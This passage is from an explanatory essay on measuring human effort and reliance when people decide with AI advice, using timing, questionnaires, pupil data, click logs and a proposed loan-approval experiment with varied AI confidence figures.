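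### Why can deciding without advice feel lighter?

Response times help explain this. On decisions 3 to 6, people took about 52 seconds to give their first answer in both versions. They then took another 43 seconds on average if they always received advice, and 23 seconds if the AI withheld advice on half of the decisions. If they still spent 43 more seconds on decisions with advice, they spent only about 3 more on those without it.

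So people did not reason for longer when there was no advice. They had already worked out an answer, and they didn't have to read an explanation of 150 to 250 words or decide whether to change their minds. The three statements about burden covered only this second stage, not how hard the financial decision was. The lower burden shows that weighing advice takes effort on top of independent reasoning, but not that independent reasoning is easy.

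Suppose that reasoning through a loan application takes 5 units of effort, weighing the AI's recommendation against one's own answer takes 2, and following the recommendation without checking takes 1. Elena, the experienced officer, reasons first and then weighs the advice, while Felix, the new one, follows it without checking.

| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Elena | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 |
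| Felix | 1 | 5 |

Removing the advice makes Elena's work lighter and Felix's heavier. This could reconcile the abstention experiment with the meal experiment, where people without AI found the task hardest. Many of the people choosing ingredients were probably like Felix, relying on the AI for much of the work. In the abstention experiment everyone had to answer first, so even people like Felix had already done the reasoning. Removing the advice should therefore have reduced their burden too, but it didn't. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who feel less expert see missing advice as a loss of help, and must also work out why it is missing.

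An answer-first design should be the most demanding for Felix, because it takes him from 1 unit to 7. Reported load hardly rose in the experiments on forcing, perhaps because some people met the requirement with little effort. Felix, for example, can enter a quick guess and then switch to the AI's recommendation.

Cau and Spano's prediction that low confidence raises load depends on people starting out like Felix. If he sees a confidence of 38%, stops deferring and reads the application, his effort rises from 1 to 5. Elena was already reading it, and she may decide from the same figure that the recommendation isn't worth weighing. Her effort would then fall from 7 to 5 while her decision became more independent. In a bank with equal numbers of Elenas and Felixes, every officer would then be reasoning alone, but average effort would have risen only from 4 to 5.

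## How can effort be measured alongside accuracy and reliance?

A researcher would need to know what each officer did on each application to find out that Felix had begun to read the applications while Elena had stopped weighing the advice. Few instruments can follow a single decision that closely. Some instruments measure how demanding the decision felt, while others measure how hard the person tried or what the person looked at.

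### Asking people

The simplest method is to ask one question after each decision. Cau and Spano used the Single Ease Question, which rates difficulty, and Tatasciore and colleagues used the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), which rates workload. Either takes a few seconds, so researchers can ask it every time and compare low-confidence cases with high-confidence ones. But a question about difficulty can miss a change in effort.

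Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, asked about both. They analysed 55 computing students who wrote three short programs, each meant to be harder than the last, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. After each program, the students rated mental effort and difficulty on nine-point scales. The averages below come from the paper's statistical model:

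| | ChatGPT: first program | ChatGPT: third program | Web search: first program | Web search: third program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Difficulty | 2.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

Effort ratings rose significantly less with ChatGPT, while the rise in difficulty ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Bergh and colleagues conclude that students with ChatGPT noticed the problems getting harder but left the extra work to the tool. This contrast is uncertain because difficulty ratings also rose less with ChatGPT, and the paper doesn't test whether the effect differed between the two ratings. Still, the effort question detected more of a difference between the groups, and it takes no longer to answer. Researchers running a loan experiment could ask participants "How hard did you think about this application?" as well as how difficult it was.

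The NASA Task Load Index has separate questions for mental demand, effort, physical demand, time pressure, performance and frustration. Researchers often average the six scores, which can hide a change in effort. For example, if a loan officer thinks harder but feels less frustrated, the average may stay the same.

Six questions are also too many to ask after every decision, so researchers usually wait until the end. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made 50 predictions with AI advice before answering any questions about load. *Precision Proactivity* adds that repeatedly stopping professionals to fill in a questionnaire would disrupt the work being studied.

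Wolczynski and colleagues also waited to ask about burden because they thought the questions might influence how participants treated the advice that followed. An officer who expects a question about effort after every application may well try harder. Researchers could check for this by never asking some participants about effort and comparing their decisions with everyone else's.

Wolczynski and colleagues took their statements from a scale that Klepsch and colleagues designed to measure the different kinds of cognitive load separately. Separate measurements could help test Cau and Spano's hypothesis. An officer might agree that "I had to keep many details of the application in mind", or that "It was hard to work out what the confidence figure meant". If low confidence increased agreement only with the second statement, the extra load would probably not come from reasoning about the applicant.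 But people may not be able to tell the two kinds of load apart, and someone confused by a complicated credit history could blame the software.

*Precision Proactivity* tried to separate the kinds of mental load without asking participants to rate them. It analysed conversations between 34 finance professionals and GPT-4o, measuring how many parts of the task each message involved and how well the message fitted with the conversation so far. The paper describes the results as proxies for load, not direct measurements. The method also needs a conversation to analyse, so it can't be used when an officer only clicks "accept".

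### Timing decisions

Software can time every decision without interrupting anyone, but people can take a long time without thinking hard. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to do simple tasks alone or with a chatbot. Those with the chatbot reported less mental effort (1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale), but they were only 7.5 seconds faster, out of about 94, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, they took 10 seconds longer than those working alone.

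People spent much of the time operating the chatbot, with an average of 48.7 seconds on the prompt and 37.6 seconds on the response. A loan officer's decision time could likewise include opening panels, reading an explanation and typing a comment, so researchers should record when each of these happens as well as the total time.

Effort comparisons can mislead when people decide for themselves whether to use AI. In the same paper's first experiment, people could choose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99). They may have turned to it when they found a task hard. When people were randomly assigned, those with the chatbot reported less effort.

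Time and reported effort agreed better in Bergh and colleagues' experiment. Students with ChatGPT spent about 16 minutes on the three programs, and the others spent 24. Bergh and colleagues did not adjust their other results for this difference, because ChatGPT had probably caused it. Likewise, in a loan experiment, if low confidence makes officers read for longer and the reading improves their decisions, holding reading time constant will remove part of the effect of low confidence.

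### Pupils and brain activity

People's pupils widen when they think harder. *RTMS* (2026), a paper on software that helps students find errors in their programs, argues for measuring pupil size because it responds to changes in mental load within seconds. Pupil size also doesn't depend on how well people judge their own effort. In principle, it could show when an officer starts to concentrate partway through an application.

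In Bergh and colleagues' experiment, however, both groups reported more effort on the later programs, but their pupils became smaller. Everyone wrote the programs in the same order, so their pupils may simply have shrunk over the session. A loan experiment could avoid this problem by giving each participant the applications in a different random order.

Pupil measurements also depend on the baseline. Bergh and colleagues compared students' pupil size during each program with their pupil size while they copied out code for five minutes. Students in the ChatGPT group rated the copying as more difficult than the first program (3.66 against 2.72), so their pupils could be smaller than at baseline even when they were working.

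The researchers could use only about 80% of the pupil recordings from the programming tasks and about a third of the heart-rate recordings. They also excluded three recordings shorter than a minute, all from students using ChatGPT, so the analysis lost some of the people who had probably done the least work. Many loan decisions take less than a minute, so the same rule would exclude them.

Pupil size and brain activity respond to more than effort. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people received music recommendations, and their brain recordings (EEG) and pupil size were related to the system's accuracy, how much they expected to like the music, and how far the result differed from what they expected. An officer's pupils might therefore widen at "38%" from surprise rather than effort. Pupils also react to light, so a bright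 warning could change their size before the officer starts thinking.

### A second task

Researchers can also measure load by giving people a second, simple task to do at the same time. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computing students were asked to read six pieces of Java code, three of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. A small motor on each student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. The more attention the code took, the slower the response should have been.

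Students reacted 11.2% more slowly on tasks with AI than on tasks without it. But their ratings on the NASA questionnaire and the Single Ease Question did not differ significantly between the two, and they scored almost the same on a quiz about the code (3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without).

White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice how much extra work the AI caused. That may be true, but the analysis used 8,048 reaction times and only about 120 answers to each questionnaire, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Students also filled in the questionnaires after a quiz they took without AI. Their ratings may have partly reflected the quiz, during which those who had just used Gemini were only 6.9% slower, compared with 12.7% slower while reading the code.

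Slow reactions don't show what took the person's attention. The students had to switch between two screens, write prompts and read the chatbot's answers. Many said they checked the answers against the code, while roughly a quarter read the AI's explanations instead of the code. Both habits could slow their reactions. Physical movement can also interfere with the measurement. White and colleagues left out the periods when students were typing, and including them would have raised the difference to 13.5%.

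In a loan experiment, only about three vibrations would fit into a 12-second decision. Researchers could use the method to compare average load across many low- and high-confidence applications, but not to measure the load of a single decision. The second task might also draw officers' attention away from the applicant.

### Recording what people open

Logs of what people do with the evidence may be the most direct sign of independent reasoning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people practised fractions, most with an AI assistant. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave complete answers only on request, so each request showed that someone had handed over the work. Everyone then took a test without AI.

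Some participants received messages about how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their learning. These messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about half. Pairing a log with a later test is useful because a log alone can't show whether people who avoided complete answers were thinking or guessing.

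Loan software could hide each detail of an application until the officer clicks on it, and log the clicks. An officer who sees the AI's estimate of 38% and then opens the income, the sum requested and the repayment period is probably comparing them. An officer who decides without opening anything can't be reasoning from those details. The log is better at ruling out independent reasoning than at proving it, since people can open a detail and ignore it. Clicking also takes effort, so some officers may read less than they would if everything were visible.

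Surprise memory questions could help measure effort. Immediately after Bergh and colleagues' programming tasks, 85% of the students who had used web search could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. Similarly, a loan officer who had compared an applicant's income with the repayments should be more likely to remember the income than one who had not.

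### An experiment to test the hypothesis

A good test would vary the AI's displayed confidence while keeping the applications the same. Suppose each participant judges 120 loan applications with a simulated AI. Before the experiment, another group judges the same applications without AI, and the researchers use that group's accuracy to divide them into 60 easy ones and 60 hard ones. Each recommendation then comes with "60% confident", "90% confident" or no figure:

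| | "60% confident" | "90% confident" | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy application, right advice | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Easy application, wrong advice | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Hard application, right advice | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Hard application, wrong advice | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 |

For each participant, the software randomly chooses which applications get wrong advice and which confidence label goes with each recommendation, so the same application appears with low confidence for some participants and high confidence for others. The advice is right as often as the labels indicate, on 24 of the 40 applications labelled 60% and 36 of the 40 labelled 90%.

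If the confidence figures are accurate, wrong advice is more common when confidence is low, as it was in the vehicle experiment. Researchers can account for this by comparing results within each row, such as how long people spend on hard applications with right advice when they see "60%" and when they see "90%". If displayed doubt raises effort, people should work harder within a row when the figure is lower. If only the difficulty of the application matters, they should work harder on the hard ones whatever figure they see.

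The last column helps show which confidence figure changes people's behaviour. If people put in more effort at 60% than with no figure, low confidence increases effort. If their effort is the same in those two cases but lower at 90%, high confidence reduces it.

Each participant sees only four wrong recommendations with high confidence, so the experiment needs many people. With 300 participants, researchers would have 1,200 such decisions. They could balance the design by making the advice equally accurate under every confidence label, but then at least one of the confidence figures would be false.

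For every application, the software would record the decision, the time taken and the details the participant opened. Most participants would also rate their effort each time, but the rest would never be asked to. A smaller group in a laboratory could also do the button-pressing task.

### Why not ask for an answer first?

The two-stage procedure that Cau and Spano suggest is poorly suited to testing whether low AI confidence makes people reason for themselves, because people have already reasoned about the case before they see the AI's confidence.

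Suppose participants spend 15 seconds on their first answer, then another 4 seconds if the AI is 60% confident or 3 seconds if it is 90% confident. The one-second gap suggests that low confidence makes them reconsider slightly more. It doesn't show whether they would have spent those first 15 seconds reading the application if they could have followed the AI from the start.

One remedy is to show the AI's confidence before its recommendation. The screen might display "The AI is 60% confident about this application", with one button that reveals the recommendation and others that open the applicant's details. Participants could open the details, give an answer or reveal the recommendation in any order. They can't copy or reverse a recommendation they haven't seen, so any answer they give before revealing it must come from the application or a guess.

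If low confidence prompts reasoning, more people should open the details before the recommendation when they see a confidence of 60% than when they see 90%. Answering before seeing the recommendation has to be optional, because requiring an answer would make everyone work something out for themselves. Most software doesn't present confidence this way, however, and a figure shown alone may get more attention than one beside a recommendation.

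Researchers can also keep the ordinary one-stage screen and log which details people open. They would still need to estimate how many people would have agreed with the AI anyway, which they can do using the group that judged the applications without AI. If 70% of that group accepted a particular loan, and 72% of people accept it when the AI recommends doing so, that is little evidence of reliance.

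### Two results that could look alike

The table below gives invented results for this experiment with the one-stage screen. The last two columns show what might happen at low confidence if people reasoned from the application or if they rejected doubtful advice by rule. In both cases, people mostly follow the AI when its confidence is high or not shown.

| | "90%" | No figure | "60%": reasoning | "60%": rejecting by rule |
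|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 95% | 92% | 80% | 30% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 10% | 15% | 75% | 82% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1.52 | 0.39 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −1.46 | −1.22 | −0.08 | 0.72 |
| Time per application | 8 s | 9 s | 17 s | 8 s |
| Details opened, out of 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Reported effort (1–7) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Reported difficulty (1–7) | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

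People who follow the rule reject wrong advice more often than people who reason, so a researcher who measured only overreliance would prefer the rule. But people who follow it also reject most of the correct advice. They are right on about 51% of the low-confidence applications, compared with 60% if they always followed the AI and 78% for people who reason.

Reported difficulty rises by the same amount in both cases. People who reject advice by rule may find the decision uncomfortable, even though they put little work into it. The Single Ease Question alone therefore could not distinguish between the two explanations, but the other measures of effort can. Sensitivity shows whether the effort helped people judge the advice.

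The results in the column without a confidence figure are close to those at 90%, so low confidence is adding effort here. If people had also taken 17 seconds and opened eight details when they saw no figure, they would have been reasoning by default, and high confidence would have led them to stop.

Real results may be less tidy. If people took 17 seconds at low confidence but still opened only three details, they were probably thinking about the figure or the software. If they opened eight details but their sensitivity didn't rise, they may have tried to reason and failed, as Felix might. The easy applications would help to test this, because even a beginner who reads them carefully should become better at spotting wrong advice on them.

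Averages can also hide differences between participants. Researchers should check whether sensitivity rose mainly among those who opened more details when the AI's confidence was low. That pattern would support the hypothesis that low AI confidence makes people reason for themselves, though these participants may differ from the others in skill as well as effort.

### What participants need to know

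Researchers can call a decision a mistake only if they know what a perfectly rational person would have done with the same information. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and 3 of those did so in only some conditions.

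In Cau and Spano's experiment, a participant who saw "accept, 38%" had good reason to follow the advice if they relied on the stated accuracy of 83%, or to reject it if they took the confidence score literally, so it would be unfair to call either choice irrational.

In the proposed experiment, participants would need to know:

- how much they earn for a right decision and lose for a wrong one
- what share of the applicants should get a loan
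- how often the AI is right with each figure, and when it shows none
- whether those rates hold separately for "accept" and "reject" recommendations.

A confidence figure can be accurate overall but misleading for a particular recommendation. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations about loan applicants, each with 60% confidence, and is right on 60 of them. It recommends accepting 80 applicants and is right on 56 (70%), but it recommends rejecting the other 20 and is right on only 4 (20%), so someone who sees "reject, 60%" should accept the loan. Hullman and colleagues therefore want researchers to make clear that a confidence figure accounts for the recommendation as well as the details of the case.

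Participants also need a way to learn how an applicant's details relate to the right decision, such as a set of past applications with the correct answers. Hullman and colleagues point out that a rational participant will keep learning from any feedback given during the experiment, so the best decision may change as they go. It would be simpler to give feedback only during practice.

Their benchmark describes someone who takes in all the information perfectly, without spending any time or effort. An experiment about effort also has to consider whether thinking is worth the time. Cau and Spano paid participants about £9 an hour, plus 12 pence for each correct decision. Suppose that reading an application raises a participant's chance of being right from 60% to 80%. The improvement is worth 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 pence, which a participant earns in just under 10 seconds at £9 an hour. If reading takes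 20 seconds and the participant could earn money elsewhere at the same rate, they would earn more by following the AI and finishing early.

An experiment with such a small bonus might suggest that low AI confidence doesn't make people reason for themselves, when reasoning just wasn't worth their time. With a bonus of 50 pence, the same improvement would be worth 10 pence, or 40 seconds of a participant's time. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating a rational participant before an experiment begins, which would reveal this problem.

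### Will people still read after a hundred applications?

People may respond differently to a confidence figure once they are used to seeing one. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define several effects that researchers should estimate separately. Their definitions concern the outcomes of decisions, but they work equally well for effort. Suppose four groups judge the same application, on which the AI is 60% confident, after 99 others:

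| First 99 applications | Application 100 | Time spent on application 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence figures | No figure | 10 s |
| No confidence figures | "60%" | 16 s |
| Confidence figures | "60%" | 12 s |
| Confidence figures | No figure | 8 s |

The immediate effect of the figure is 6 extra seconds, the difference between the first two groups. The habituation effect is −4 seconds, because people who are used to the figures take 12 seconds instead of 16. The overall effect is therefore 2 extra seconds. The last group spends 2 seconds less than people who never had figures. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference a skilling effect, and a negative one could mean that people had got out of the habit of checking.

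After-effects could appear quickly. White and colleagues' students were still reacting more slowly in the quiz that came straight after they had used Gemini.

The 120-application experiment can't separate these effects, because every participant sees a mixture of applications with and without figures. Wang and Baiocchi show that such mixtures can also give misleading averages. In a simplified version of one of their examples, people's decisions match an AI's recommendation 50% of the time when they can't see it, 60% the first time they see it, and 80% if they have always had it. Suppose people in a trial see the advice on a random half of the cases. If agreement depends on how often they have recently seen advice, they will agree with it about 70% of the time when it is shown. The estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, but the effect would be 30 in a workplace where people always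 have the AI.

One design gives some people the AI throughout and others no AI, while the rest start or stop using it at different times. Dividing the session into five blocks produces ten such schedules. This design requires more participants because fewer of them contribute to each comparison, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest a simpler one when participants are scarce.

A loan experiment could apply these schedules to the confidence figures and still choose randomly between 60% and 90% each time a figure appears. Researchers could then see whether people who open eight details the first time they see "60%" still do so after seeing it fifty times, or have settled on a rule like Dan's.
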